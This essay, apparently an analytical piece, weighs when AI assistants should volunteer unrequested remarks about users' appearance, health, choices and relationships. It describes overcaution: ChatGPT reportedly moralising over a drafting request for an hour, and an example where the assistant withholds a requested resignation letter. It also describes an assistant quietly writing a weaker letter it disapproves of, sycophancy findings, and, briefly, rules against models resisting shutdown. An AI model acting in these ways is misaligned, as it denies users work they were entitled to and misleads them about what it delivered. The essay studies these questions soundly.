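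Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's approach, which relies on principles and rules of action, with the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its assistant, Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. A rule against unrequested personal comments is predictable, but it would stop an assistant from mentioning the stain when it matters. An assistant guided by a tactful character could handle the stain, but users would find it harder to predict what it will bring up.

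Microsoft AI published its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes it as a 37-page draft meant to guide the development of models from 2027. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) highlights provisions that forbid Microsoft's in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Those provisions concern human control over AI, so they give little indication of whether a Microsoft model should volunteer judgments nobody asked for.

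### Letting users choose

Developers can avoid some of these decisions by letting users set how candid the assistant is. After a 2025 update made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, OpenAI said that "a single default can't capture every preference" among its 500 million weekly users and users should have more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

The levels of authority already allow for this, because an explicit instruction from a user, such as "always tell me if I look a mess", overrides a guideline. But in its own consumer products, OpenAI doesn't let personalisation override anything above the guideline level, so a user's preference for good news shouldn't stop the assistant from following its stronger rules.

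A single setting for candour would be too crude because people's wishes differ by subject. Someone may want blunt criticism of their essays but not of their marriage. KIberblick reports that, under the new Spec, the model should not store a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so. A user who once asked for a harsh opinion of an outfit has not asked for harsh opinions in general. Separate settings for appearance, money and relationships would match people's wishes more closely, but the menu would be longer and fewer people would finish it.

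Settings can also keep remarks from the people who most need them. Someone making an unwise purchase may turn off comments on spending because they expect to hear some. In the birthday case, a partner who reads the user's phone could turn off comments on relationships.

The largest gap concerns people who never choose a setting, because the developer still has to decide for them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users choose whether to hear about stains, and the other 900 never open the menu. If 600 of those 900 would want to know, an assistant that stays silent by default fails those 600, and one that speaks up by default bothers the other 300.

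The two errors also differ in how easily users can correct them. Someone who gets an unwelcome remark can tell the assistant to stop, but someone whose assistant never mentions stains has no reason to look for a setting that would change this. This favours speaking by default when an unwanted remark does little harm, with an easy way to turn such remarks off. It doesn't favour commenting on weight by default, because the first remark could do serious harm before the user had a chance to object.

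The assistant could infer how candid each user wants it to be instead of waiting for them to choose. The 2025 rule on personal comments permits this, since a user's history can override a guideline. But the user may not realise the assistant has made an inference, and so can't correct it. OpenAI's new version is stricter on a related matter. Users can explicitly ask the model to adopt a particular viewpoint, but it should not adopt one by guessing at their preferences, according to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026). A developer could likewise require an explicit request for candour about bodies and partners, but let the assistant rely on context for stains and missing digits.

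Users who never change a setting still don't all get the same assistant. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of OpenAI's announcements, includes a ChatGPT update, released the same day as the new Spec, that reduced overly flattering language. The update applied to people on the free and cheapest plans and to those not signed in. On two more expensive plans, it changed only the model that ChatGPT can switch to when users reach their message limits. How much unrequested praise people hear can therefore depend on their plan, as well as on what they have told the assistant about themselves.

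## Should an assistant comment on how someone looks?

The benefits and harms of commenting on someone's appearance differ enough between kinds of remarks that an assistant needs a separate rule for each. A user can change a stained shirt in a minute, needs a doctor for a suspicious mole, and can't change their weight right away. A compliment doesn't call for any action.

### Stains, labels and open zips

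The case for commenting is strongest for small accidents, such as a stained shirt. In experiments by Abi-Esber and colleagues, people wanted to hear about these problems more than others guessed. The comment is most useful when somebody is about to see the user, for example at a job interview. A stain hardly matters if the user is cooking at home. If a user asks an assistant to crop a photo for their CV, pointing out a label sticking out of the collar is arguably part of the task.

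An assistant shouldn't comment on a user's appearance just because the user could fix something quickly. A user could shave or take off a hat within minutes, but they may have chosen to look that way. Hardly anyone chooses to leave their zip open, so mentioning it doesn't challenge a choice.

An assistant should be more careful about pointing out marks on skin than marks on clothes. If it mistakes a fabric pattern for a stain, the user is briefly annoyed, but if it mistakes a birthmark for a smear of chocolate, it has told someone that their face looks dirty. It may also repeat the mistake with the same person, because the birthmark appears in every photo. An error rate of one photo in 1,000 could therefore mean that one user in 1,000 hears the remark about every photo they send.

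### Signs of illness

An *incidental finding* is something a doctor discovers while looking for something else. *Case and Commentary* (2004), a teaching case in medical ethics, describes a general surgeon who has just operated on a cyst and notices an irregular mole on the patient's back. He has no background in dermatology and doesn't know the patient's other risk factors for melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer. Removing the mole would leave only a tiny wound, and the patient's wife is waiting down the hall.

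If the surgeon tells the patient about the mole afterwards, the patient can decide what to do. Removing it on the spot would take that decision away from him, and consulting his wife first would mean she found out before he did. Similarly, an assistant that can act as well as talk might mention a mole to the user, but it shouldn't alert a relative or book an appointment without asking.

A doctor's duty to disclose depends partly on the doctor's relationship with the person. In Australia, for example, a doctor who fails to tell a patient about a possibly dangerous sign may face a negligence claim, even if the doctor noticed it by chance. The doctor has no such legal duty to a stranger at the next table in a restaurant, except perhaps in an emergency.

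Wang, Korta and colleagues (2017), in *Trends in unsolicited dermatologic opinions*, asked directors of American dermatology training programmes and their trainees whether they would speak up in four situations.

| Situation | Directors who would speak | Trainees who would speak |
|---|---|---|
| Possible melanoma on a stranger in a gym locker room | 94% | 78% |
| Possible squamous cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, on a stranger at the beach | 41% | 33% |
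| Possible actinic keratoses, rough patches caused by sun damage, on a stranger in a clothes shop | 3% | 5% |
| Possible basal cell carcinoma on a hospital patient they are seeing about a drug reaction | 100% | 96% |

Basal cell carcinoma rarely kills, so the last row suggests that the doctor's role matters as well as the danger. But only 34 directors and 76 trainees replied, and saying you would approach a stranger is easier than doing it.

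Writers on medical ethics have proposed conditions for a doctor to approach a stranger. The risk should be serious, the person should be someone who is probably unaware of it, and the doctor should be fairly sure of the diagnosis, though less certainty is acceptable if the danger is great enough. *Melanoma in the shopping mall* offers a utilitarian argument for speaking up, one based on good and bad consequences. The speaking threshold also weighs consequences, and for melanoma the benefit of a wanted remark can be very large. Five-year survival approaches 99 per cent when doctors find it early, according to *Evaluating GPT-5 for Melanoma Detection Using Dermoscopic Images* (Wang, Amugo and colleagues, 2025).

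### How well do assistants recognise skin cancer?

An assistant has more trouble meeting the condition about certainty. Two studies tested general-purpose models on photographs of skin lesions that doctors had diagnosed by biopsy. In *From ABCD to AI*, Andrei, Nodiți-Cuc and colleagues (2026) had three models classify the lesion in each of 100 close-ups as benign or malignant. In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) asked two models for the three most likely diagnoses in each of 656 photographs, and counted a lesion as flagged if any of the three was a cancer.

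| Study | Model | Cancers flagged | Harmless lesions not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrei and colleagues | GPT-5 | 48% | 82% |
| Andrei and colleagues | Gemini 3 | 48% | 94% |
| Andrei and colleagues | Grok 4 | 52% | 82% |
| Bhagwat and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.2 | 67% | 43% |
| Bhagwat and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 23% |

The models in the first study missed about half of the cancers, while those in the second raised far more false alarms. The studies used different models and photographs, but their different questions probably explain part of the contrast, since a list of three diagnoses is more likely to include a cancer than a single verdict is. A developer could therefore change the balance between misses and false alarms by changing which question the assistant answers about a photo.

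False alarms matter more when cancer is rare. Suppose one in 1,000 of the moles in users' photos is cancerous. Among 100,000 moles, an assistant with ChatGPT 5.2's error rates would flag 67 of the 100 cancers and about 57,000 harmless moles, or roughly 850 false alarms for each cancer found. With Gemini 3's error rates, it would raise about 125 false alarms for each cancer found but miss 52 of the 100 cancers.

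The true ratios would probably be lower, because the harmless lesions in these studies had all looked worrying enough for a biopsy, and ordinary moles should be easier to recognise. Even so, at 850 false alarms per cancer found, warning users is worthwhile only if finding a cancer does more than 850 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. That may be true if we count only the effects on the user. But 57,000 worried people would also compete for appointments with patients who needed them, and some would have a harmless mole cut out.

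More recent models still make serious mistakes. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, Lynch (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 two images of each of 200 lesions, one taken through a dermatologist's magnifying lens. Each model chose the right diagnosis from six options about 42 per cent of the time, and both said that a patient with a melanoma on the ear could be discharged. An image-recognition network from 2015, which Lynch had trained further on skin images for about 20 minutes, was right 62 per cent of the time.

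This suggests that a developer who wants an assistant to check skin should connect it to a specialised program, though such programs have limits too. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a study in which an AI model raised far fewer false alarms than physicians, but expert dermatologists were still best at detecting cancers.

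General models seem to do better on everyday skin complaints. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) used 78 cases that patients had photographed themselves. The first choice of Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper Google model, matched the leading diagnosis of two dermatologists in 29.1 per cent of comparisons. A third dermatologist's first choice matched it in 28.6 per cent, so specialists also find these photos hard to read. However, the models' confidence ratings poorly predicted how often they agreed with the dermatologists, which makes it hard for an assistant to judge when it is confident enough to speak up.

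Errors also affect some users more than others. In Bhagwat and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 2.10 out of 3 on cancers in the lightest skin and 0.65 on those in the darkest.

An assistant may have better reason to mention a mole that has changed than one that only looks odd, because change is a recognised warning sign. If it had stored a user's holiday photos, it could say that a mole looks larger than it did in March, and the user could then check. But none of these studies gave a model photos of the same lesion taken months apart, and a mole can also look larger because the camera was closer.

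### Weight and style

The invented numbers for a comment on body weight gave a speaking threshold of 0.9. Evidence from doctors suggests this is too cautious. *Screening and brief intervention for obesity in primary care* (Aveyard, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) tested what happens when doctors raise weight with patients who have come about something else. Researchers weighed people in waiting rooms at 57 practices in southern England, and 1,882 patients with obesity took part. At the end of each appointment, the doctor opened a sealed envelope that assigned the patient to one of two 30-second conversations.

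In one version, the doctor offered treatment. The sample script begins, "While you're here, I just wanted to talk about your weight." The doctor says the best way to lose weight is to attend a group such as Slimming World, which is free through the National Health Service, and offers to refer the patient immediately. If the patient agrees, the person who weighed them books a place on the 12-week course, and the doctor asks to see them again in four weeks. In the other, the doctor only advised the patient that losing weight would benefit their health.

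| | Offer of treatment | Advice only |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 940 | 942 |
| Attended a weight-loss group | 40% | 9% |
| Average weight loss after a year | 2.43 kg | 1.04 kg |
| Lost at least 5% of their weight | 25% | 14% |
| Rated the conversation inappropriate | 15 people | 15 people |

81 per cent of patients found the conversation both appropriate and helpful, and only four found it neither. The doctors had been nervous about raising the subject. In 17 per cent of the recordings the researchers checked, the doctors presented the offer as someone else's idea, using phrases such as "the trial would like to offer you referral".

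Patients found advice about their weight just as acceptable without an offer of help as with one, so they probably tolerated the subject because of what the two conversations had in common. Patients expect a doctor to talk about their health, and these patients had agreed to join the study and been weighed minutes earlier. About one in six of the people invited had refused. Doctors could also leave out anyone with a history of eating disorders or anyone who was upset that day. An assistant looking at a recipe photo has no such role, consent or medical history to rely on.

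The offer mattered because a free place on a course gives people something new, while a bare remark about their weight tells them little. Aveyard and colleagues attribute the difference in weight loss mainly to more patients attending a programme. An assistant could offer to write a meal plan, but the trial is no reason to expect the same results from that.

The trial had no group whose doctors said nothing about weight, so it can't show that advice alone is better than silence. Patients also rated the conversation immediately afterwards, and the researchers did not measure harm. If a patient went home and began skipping meals, the researchers would have recorded only the weight loss.

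An assistant should still discuss weight when it is relevant to the question. Someone who asks why their knees hurt would reasonably expect the subject to come up, and the assistant can ask what they weigh instead of guessing from a photo.

Style is different because there is usually no correct answer. "Those trousers don't suit you" expresses a taste, and a user with unusual taste may have dressed that way on purpose. An assistant that gave millions of people the same opinion might also lead them to dress more alike. The assistant has a better reason to speak when an outfit conflicts with the user's plans. If the user is packing jeans for a black-tie event, it can mention the dress code without judging the jeans.

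### Compliments

OpenAI's 2025 rule on personal comments discourages unprompted praise as well as criticism. This may seem overcautious, since people tend to enjoy compliments more than the giver expects. In *Why a Simple Act of Kindness Is Not as Simple* (2020), the psychologists Erica Boothby and Vanessa Bohns found that people underestimated how good their compliments would make the recipient feel, which affected how likely they were to give one. *Insufficiently complimentary?* (2021) reports nine experiments that support this finding. Behavioral Scientist's *No Need to Shout* suggests that we underestimate the effect because hardly anyone tells us later how much our compliment pleased them.

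These studies are about compliments between people. Part of the pleasure is that another person noticed something and took the trouble to mention it. An assistant can compliment every user without any trouble, and users who realise this may value its praise less.

Compliments on appearance may also harm the recipient without her noticing. Calogero, Herbozo and Thompson (2009) studied *self-objectification*, in which people come to see themselves mainly as something for others to look at. In *Complimentary Weightism*, they surveyed 220 college women about comments on their looks. Women who felt good about the compliments they received also reported more dissatisfaction with their bodies and more *body surveillance*, the habit of monitoring how their bodies look. How often they received comments didn't predict either.

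A survey like this can't show that compliments caused the dissatisfaction, because women who already worry about their bodies may get more pleasure from reassurance. *Positive and Negative Appearance-Related Feedback and Weight Status* (Herbozo and Thompson, 2009) reports that people who received more positive comments on their appearance had higher self-esteem, but this is also only a correlation. The two findings are compatible, since a compliment can please someone and also remind them that other people are looking at them.

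The wording of a compliment probably matters too. "You look slimmer" implies that the user looked worse before, and they may have lost the weight through illness, grief or an eating disorder. "That scarf goes well with the coat" is safer because it praises a choice.

### Live cameras and smart glasses

A user who sends a photo has chosen which one to send. On a video call, the user chooses when to start but may forget about the camera. They might call about a leaking tap while wearing a dressing gown. The assistant can't avoid seeing the dressing gown, but Snedegar's account of meddling suggests that this doesn't make it the assistant's business to comment on it.

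Video also gives an assistant more chances to be wrong. Suppose it checks the user's clothes once a minute and mistakenly sees a stain in 2 per cent of checks. If the errors were independent, a half-hour call would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. But video can help the assistant catch its mistakes. A shadow usually shifts on the shirt when the user moves, while a stain stays in place, so the assistant could wait to mention a mark until it had seen it from several angles.

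The assistant must also consider who else can hear. A spoken remark about a stain could embarrass someone in a meeting more than the stain would, so a private written note would be better.

The camera on smart glasses normally points away from the wearer, so it mostly records other people, who haven't agreed to it. An assistant in the glasses could look for moles on every bare arm the wearer passes. The wearer would then have to decide whether to worry a stranger based on a program that often mistakes harmless lesions for cancer. The favourable ratings for ProAgent, the smart-glasses system, don't show how people would react to warnings about strangers' moles, because ProAgent volunteered things like bus times and discounts.

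Some people have good reason to want an assistant to comment regularly on how they look. A blind user, for example, can't check a mirror and may want to hear about every stain and mismatched sock. Users who want this can tell the assistant once, and its later remarks will then be ones they asked for.

### A rule for each kind of remark

An assistant should mention an accident such as a stain if someone is about to see the user and there is still time to fix it. It should answer the user's question first, then describe the stain once without calling the user untidy. A critic could object that what counts as an accident depends on taste, since some people wear ripped jeans on purpose. Over time, the assistant could enforce a single idea of neatness, perhaps more strictly for women than for men. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the list of accidents short and leaving out anything the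 user might have chosen.

At current error rates, an assistant should not search users' photos for suspicious moles. It should mention a mole if the user has already drawn attention to it, for example by asking which concealer would cover it, or if there is a striking sign, such as clear growth or bleeding. It should describe what is visible and suggest showing it to a doctor, without naming a disease. Even occasional warnings carry a risk, because a user who has received one may assume that the next mole is harmless if the assistant doesn't mention it. The assistant can explain that it doesn't check for skin cancer, but the user may remember the warning longer than the explanation.

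The assistant should not comment on weight or style unless the user asks or the answer depends on it. The weight trial is the best argument against this rule. Doctors often avoid the subject for fear of offending, yet very few patients in the trial objected, and a silent assistant may be making the same mistake with people who rarely see a doctor. A new trial could compare an assistant's offer of help with silence and follow users long enough to detect disordered eating. Until that is done, developers whose assistants offer such help unasked would be risking serious harm to some users for a benefit that nobody has measured.

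An assistant should not volunteer compliments on a user's body. It can praise an outfit the user is plainly showing off, because someone who captions a photo "new coat!" is close to asking for a reaction. Under this rule, someone who hears few kind words from anyone else will sometimes miss a small pleasure. The compliment studies suggest that developers, like other people, may underestimate how much a compliment would have meant to that person.

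## Should an assistant question a choice it was only asked to help with?

The user with the boat loan wants help with a form and hasn't asked whether to buy the boat. The assistant has to read the interest rate, the repayments and the user's income to fill in the form, and it could easily conclude that the loan is a mistake. Political philosophers call interfering with someone's choice for that person's own good *paternalism*, and they have long debated when it is permissible. They mostly have laws in mind, but their arguments also help to decide which remarks an assistant should make about the loan.

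### Soft and hard paternalism

In John Stuart Mill's best-known example, a person is about to walk across a damaged bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. *Soft paternalism* permits holding him back, but only to find out whether he knows about the damage and is crossing voluntarily. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets him go. *Hard paternalism* sometimes permits stopping him even then.

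The American philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted soft paternalism but rejected hard paternalism. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes Feinberg's rule that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when it must step in temporarily to find out whether it is. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg thought that preventing self-harm was always a good reason for a criminal law if the harm was less than voluntary, and never if it was voluntary.

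Soft paternalism distinguishes a walker who doesn't know that a bridge is damaged from one who knows and wants to cross anyway. The test for a warranted remark likewise distinguishes a boat buyer who hasn't noticed a fee from one who has read the whole contract.

Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes two liberal arguments against interfering. The first is that permitting paternalism tends to do more harm than good in the long run. The second is that people have a right of autonomy, which paternalism violates even when it works.

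Mill's practical reason for not interfering in people's choices was that outsiders apply general rules to individual cases they don't understand. An assistant may know how boat loans affect most household budgets but not that this buyer's sister has promised to pay half.

### Can a single remark be paternalistic?

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill allowed people to offer others advice about their own affairs, or even force it on them, as long as the person advised remained "the final judge". By that standard, an assistant asked to fill in a loan form for a boat may give its opinion of the purchase if it then fills in the form, since the remark doesn't stop the user from signing.

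Tsai (2014) takes a stricter view in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*. Giving someone reasons can be paternalistic if the speaker acts out of distrust in the person's ability to decide, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is theirs to settle. Suppose the boat buyer is an accountant and the assistant explains how compound interest works. The explanation is correct and she can ignore it, but it implies that she can't manage her own money. Pointing out a £300 fee on page four would imply only that she may have missed it.

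A program might not distrust anyone, so it might not meet Tsai's condition about motive. But the user can feel distrusted, and a developer who has the assistant explain interest to every user may doubt that they understand it.

*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees with Tsai that giving reasons can be disrespectful, but argues that the wrong lies in acting against the person's will. Better wording will often solve a problem of distrust, but on this view an assistant told "just fill in the form, please" should not offer even a tactful opinion of the boat, because that would go against the user's will.

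Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is because it interferes in a person's inquiry for the sake of their knowledge. This may explain why the buyer would be annoyed when the assistant reopens a question they settled weeks ago. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, defends persuasion on moral matters as an essential way of recognising that other people are rational. An assistant that keeps quiet because it assumes the user can't cope with an argument could therefore be condescending too, although buying a boat isn't mainly a moral matter.

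*Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5* quotes a more practical checklist from a book by the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman. Its criteria include whether an intervention is invited, whether it is voluntary or coercive, and whether it comes from a competitive market or a monopoly. A remark about the loan is uninvited, but it is voluntary and comes from a competitive market, since the buyer can ignore it or use another assistant. The remark is harder to justify by these criteria if the lender accepts applications only through its own assistant, because the buyer then has to sit through it to get the loan.

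### Before the work, after it or instead of it

A remark puts more pressure on the user if they have to deal with it before getting any help. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI gives the example of a user who is fed up with their job, plans to quit the next day and asks for a resignation letter that is professional but makes clear they are tired of missing out on promotions. The user has previously said that their priorities are saving for a home and having a stable income.

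OpenAI approves of a reply in which the assistant says it wants to pause before drafting the resignation letter, points out that quitting without another income could delay the down payment, and suggests alternatives. It counts a reply that simply provides the letter as a violation.

Soft paternalism gives some support to the reminder, because someone this angry may not be thinking about the house. It is harder to see why the resignation letter has to wait, since writing it doesn't end anyone's job and the user has until the next day to decide whether to hand it in. The guideline this example illustrates calls only for a brief note. Under another OpenAI guideline, the assistant should start on the task while asking clarifying questions, when that is feasible.

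OpenAI handles a suspected mistake in code differently. Suppose a user asks the assistant to add type labels, which state what kind of data each variable holds, to a function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function starts with zero as its answer and replaces it only when it finds something smaller, so it would wrongly return zero for the list 3, 5, 8. In a chat, the assistant should add the labels without fixing the suspected bug, then describe the bug and suggest a fix.

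If a developer has asked for only the modified code, the assistant should return it without a note, because the output may go to another program, which a sentence of English could break. Nobody then hears about any bug the assistant noticed. The same could happen if a lender's website used an assistant to fill in loan forms automatically. Developers could avoid this by giving the assistant a separate place to put warnings for a person to read.

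If the assistant puts its remark after the work, some users will copy the work and never read the remark. Suppose 100 users ask for a resignation letter, and ten of them would hold off if they thought about their savings. If the assistant withholds the letter and first reminds users about their savings, all ten read the reminder. If it puts the reminder below the letter, perhaps seven do. Withholding the letter therefore helps three more people but makes the other 90 wait for a letter they still want.

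That is worthwhile if the benefit of helping one of the three is more than 30 times the harm of one wait. Losing a salary is far worse than waiting a minute, so OpenAI's choice is easier to defend than it first appears. But the assistant could also avoid the wait by putting one sentence about the savings above the letter, in the same reply, where nearly everyone would read it.

An assistant could also object by refusing to fill in the loan form until the buyer reconsiders. Most buyers would then fill it in themselves, losing half an hour and some goodwill toward the assistant. But a buyer who can't read the language of the form might lose the loan. For that person, the refusal comes close to hard paternalism, because the assistant is using their dependence on it to overrule their decision.

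### The angry email

In the angry-email example that Mowshowitz quotes from the October 2026 Model Spec, the user already knows what the email says and who will read it, but may not have thought about it calmly and might regret sending it.

Feinberg's rule could cover this case if rage makes a choice less than voluntary, but that idea is easy to apply too broadly. A tenant whose landlord has ignored a broken boiler for a month may be both furious and right. The assistant can't tell from the email's tone whether the tenant will regret sending it, and a warning about tone may sound like siding with the landlord.

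The assistant can give the user time to think without judging the email. If the user has asked it to send the message, it could save a draft and ask whether to send it now or in the morning. This resembles holding the walker back from the bridge just long enough to check. If the user only wants a draft, they already have a pause before sending it, so the assistant has less reason to say anything.

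OpenAI's 2025 document has a similar example, in which a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails. The assistant proposes archiving them instead, so the user can recover any they need later. Making a choice easier to undo is often better than commenting on it, because the assistant doesn't have to express doubt about the user's judgment. But the assistant can't make a resignation easier to undo. OpenAI also warns that frequent requests for confirmation could teach users to approve everything automatically.

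### The complaint about moralising

*Product feedback about unsolicited advice*, an August 2026 post on OpenAI's community forum, describes what can happen when an assistant doesn't let an objection go. The user had asked ChatGPT to draft a message based on their understanding of how a dating website may use automated tactics to keep people engaged. They report that ChatGPT gave its own opinions about what they should and shouldn't say, and that the argument that followed lasted more than an hour. The user was waiting to speak to a doctor about a medical concern at the time, and says the argument left them angry and anxious.

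This is one person's account, and the post doesn't include the conversation. ChatGPT may have had a good reason to object, for instance if the draft accused a real person of being a bot. But even a good objection rarely takes an hour to explain. The user also makes Mill's point about outsiders, complaining that ChatGPT overrode their intent with "no knowledge of the actual circumstances".

The user wants ChatGPT to leave unsolicited opinions out of routine drafting, editing, rewriting and translation. A strict rule against them would prevent a good deal of irritation, but it could also stop the assistant from mentioning that a letter is addressed to the wrong company. A narrower rule would let the assistant point out mistakes in carrying out the user's plan but not argue with the plan itself.

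OpenAI has also criticised moralising. When it announced the February 2025 Model Spec, it endorsed letting people explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". In one example from the Model Spec, a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. OpenAI rejects a reply that argues for adoption on ethical grounds, because its "overly moralistic tone" might alienate people with valid reasons for choosing a breeder.

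OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a broader reason for restraint. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That argument is about obeying instructions, but it also applies to unrequested comments. A company whose assistant expressed doubts about every boat loan could change how many people buy boats, even if the assistant never refused a request.

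A developer that trains an assistant to object less may also make it more sycophantic. In 2026 research quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38 per cent of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance about spirituality, and 25 per cent of those about relationships. An assistant can therefore be too agreeable even when people want its advice. The figures don't measure how often Claude should have questioned a choice unasked, because these people had asked for guidance.

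### Which factors should count?

Five factors seem relevant to whether an assistant should question a choice: the stakes, how easily the user can undo the choice, whether it conflicts with the user's stated goals, whether the user already knows what the assistant would point out, and how reliable the assistant is on that subject. The speaking threshold combines these factors.

A remark about a choice is likely to be warranted only if the assistant is right, the point is news to the user, and it matters by the user's own goals. Call the probabilities of these r, u and g. If they are independent, the probability that the remark is warranted is

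p = r × u × g

Stakes and reversibility affect B, the benefit of a wanted remark. C is the downside of an unwanted one. The table applies this to three remarks about the boat loan, using invented numbers. In the second row, the user has said they are saving for a house.

| Remark | r | u | g | p | B | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contract includes a £300 fee | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 10 | 2 | 0.17 |
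| The repayments would use up your house deposit | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 30 | 5 | 0.14 |
| Boats are a waste of money | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 30 | 5 | 0.14 |

The assistant should make the first two remarks and leave out the third, because almost everyone who buys a boat has heard that boats are expensive. The second and third remarks have the same stakes, so high stakes alone don't justify a remark. Because the three probabilities multiply, a low value for any one of them can rule a remark out.

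High stakes can make it more likely that the user has already thought of the assistant's concern. People tend to think longest about their largest purchases, so someone buying a boat has probably considered the price more carefully than someone buying a kettle. An angry email to a friend is an exception, because the user may be risking the friendship after two minutes' thought. An assistant should therefore consider how long the user seems to have thought about a choice, as well as how much depends on it.

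The bug shows that a remark doesn't need high stakes either. The function's purpose is clear, the assistant can check its suspicion by running the code, and a user who knew about the bug would probably have fixed it. All three probabilities are high, and a short note at the end takes almost no time to read.

The resignation letter is a harder case. Quitting without another job would surely slow the user's saving, but the user almost certainly knows that their salary will stop, and may have decided that leaving matters more than the house. The main reasons for the reminder are therefore how much is at stake and how hard it is to take back a resignation.

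Reversibility can also mislead an assistant. If the buyer can cancel the loan within 14 days, mentioning the fee now is less useful, but only if the buyer learns of the fee before then. The right to cancel doesn't help if the fee first appears on a statement after 30 days.

An assistant's reliability varies from claim to claim, even within a single reply. It can read a fee from a contract almost perfectly and still be a poor judge of whether the buyer will enjoy sailing. If it states both with the same confidence, the buyer may disbelieve the fee as well as the opinion.

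### Say it once, then help

These factors suggest that an assistant should usually state its concern once and then do what the user asked. OpenAI's guideline on conflicting goals supports this approach and says the assistant should never become "annoying, persistent, or argumentative". In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat after the assistant has mentioned the scientific consensus. The assistant replies that scientists disagree but that it isn't there to persuade the user.

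One remark is usually enough, because a second mostly adds pressure rather than information. After the assistant has mentioned the house deposit, the chance that the point is still news to the user falls from 0.4 to perhaps 0.05. The probability that a second remark is warranted is then 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.8, or about 0.03, well below the threshold of 0.14.

The rule would have helped the user on the forum, who complained partly about length. ChatGPT could have raised its doubt in one sentence and then written the message. The user might still have disliked that sentence, but it wouldn't have taken up an hour.

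However, a user who was told something may not have taken it in. If the buyer replies "great, so no extra costs", the assistant should mention the fee again. A reminder can also make sense just before a step that can't be undone. A buyer who heard about the fee in March may have forgotten it by June, when they ask the assistant to submit the form.

It is also unclear what counts as raising a concern once. A user might revise a resignation letter in five separate chats, and an assistant that brings up their savings in each one is nagging, even though it never repeats itself within a conversation. An assistant helping someone buy a boat could also mention the fee, mooring costs, insurance and resale value in separate remarks, each only once, and still draw the buyer into an argument about the purchase. The limit should therefore apply to the whole decision, and the assistant should make its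 most important points in one remark.

An assistant can easily break the second half of the rule without the user noticing. If it disapproves of the resignation, it might write a vague letter that leaves out the missed promotions, just as it might write a less warm birthday verse without saying why. OpenAI's 2025 rule against a model changing parts of a text the user didn't ask it to change covers a similar case. An assistant that has agreed to help should write the letter as well as it would for someone whose decision it approved of.

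The rule fails most seriously when the user is being deceived. Suppose someone asks for help with a form that will transfer their savings to a "safe account" because a caller claiming to be from their bank told them to. Banks don't make such calls, and this is a common fraud. The assistant warns them, and they answer, "I know, please go ahead." The caller may have told them to expect warnings and ignore them.

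Under the say-it-once rule, the assistant would now help with the transfer. Soft paternalism supports doing more, because the user still believes something false about who will receive the money. The assistant should decline to complete the form and suggest that the user hang up and call the number on their bank card. If the assistant is wrong, a genuine payment arrives an hour late. The same argument doesn't justify delaying the boat loan, because a buyer who says they know about the mooring fees probably does.

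## Should an assistant judge the people in a user's life?

Unlike an unfair remark about a boat, an unfair remark about a partner can harm someone who isn't in the conversation. The partner in the birthday case doesn't know the assistant might have an opinion of them, and can't correct it if it has a fact wrong.

So far, the speaking threshold has included only a remark's effects on the user. Suppose a warranted remark about a partner has a benefit of 10, and an unwarranted one harms the user by 5. The threshold is then 5/15, or about 0.33. If an unwarranted remark also harms the partner by 10, the threshold rises to 15/25, or 0.6.

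An assistant usually has only the user's account of a relationship, and the user is probably more likely to mention a bad day than a good one. Suppose a couple has two bad days in a 30-day month, and one partner tells the assistant about both of them but only two of the 28 good days. Half of the days in the assistant's records would then be bad, though bad days made up only about 7 per cent of the month.

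An assistant that sours a friendship may also gain from it, because a user who sees less of a friend may talk to the assistant more. OpenAI writes in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it doesn't aim to hold people's attention, but that it does look at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Someone who has fallen out with their friends might return more often too, so frequent returns don't show whether an assistant is helping users or isolating them. Later that year, OpenAI added a test for emotional reliance, described in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

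### What outsiders notice

The main argument for speaking up is that people are poor judges of their own relationships. The psychologists Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross studied 74 college students who were dating someone. They asked the students, their roommates and their parents how serious, satisfied and in love the couple were. They checked which couples were still together six months later and again after a year.

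Roommates made the most accurate predictions about students' relationships, followed by parents and then the students themselves. The American Psychological Association reported these findings in a 1997 press release, *Psychologists Explore Why Relationships Last*, and MacDonald and Ross published the research in 1999. The students were consistently too optimistic, and MacDonald and Ross thought they focused too much on the good parts of the relationship.

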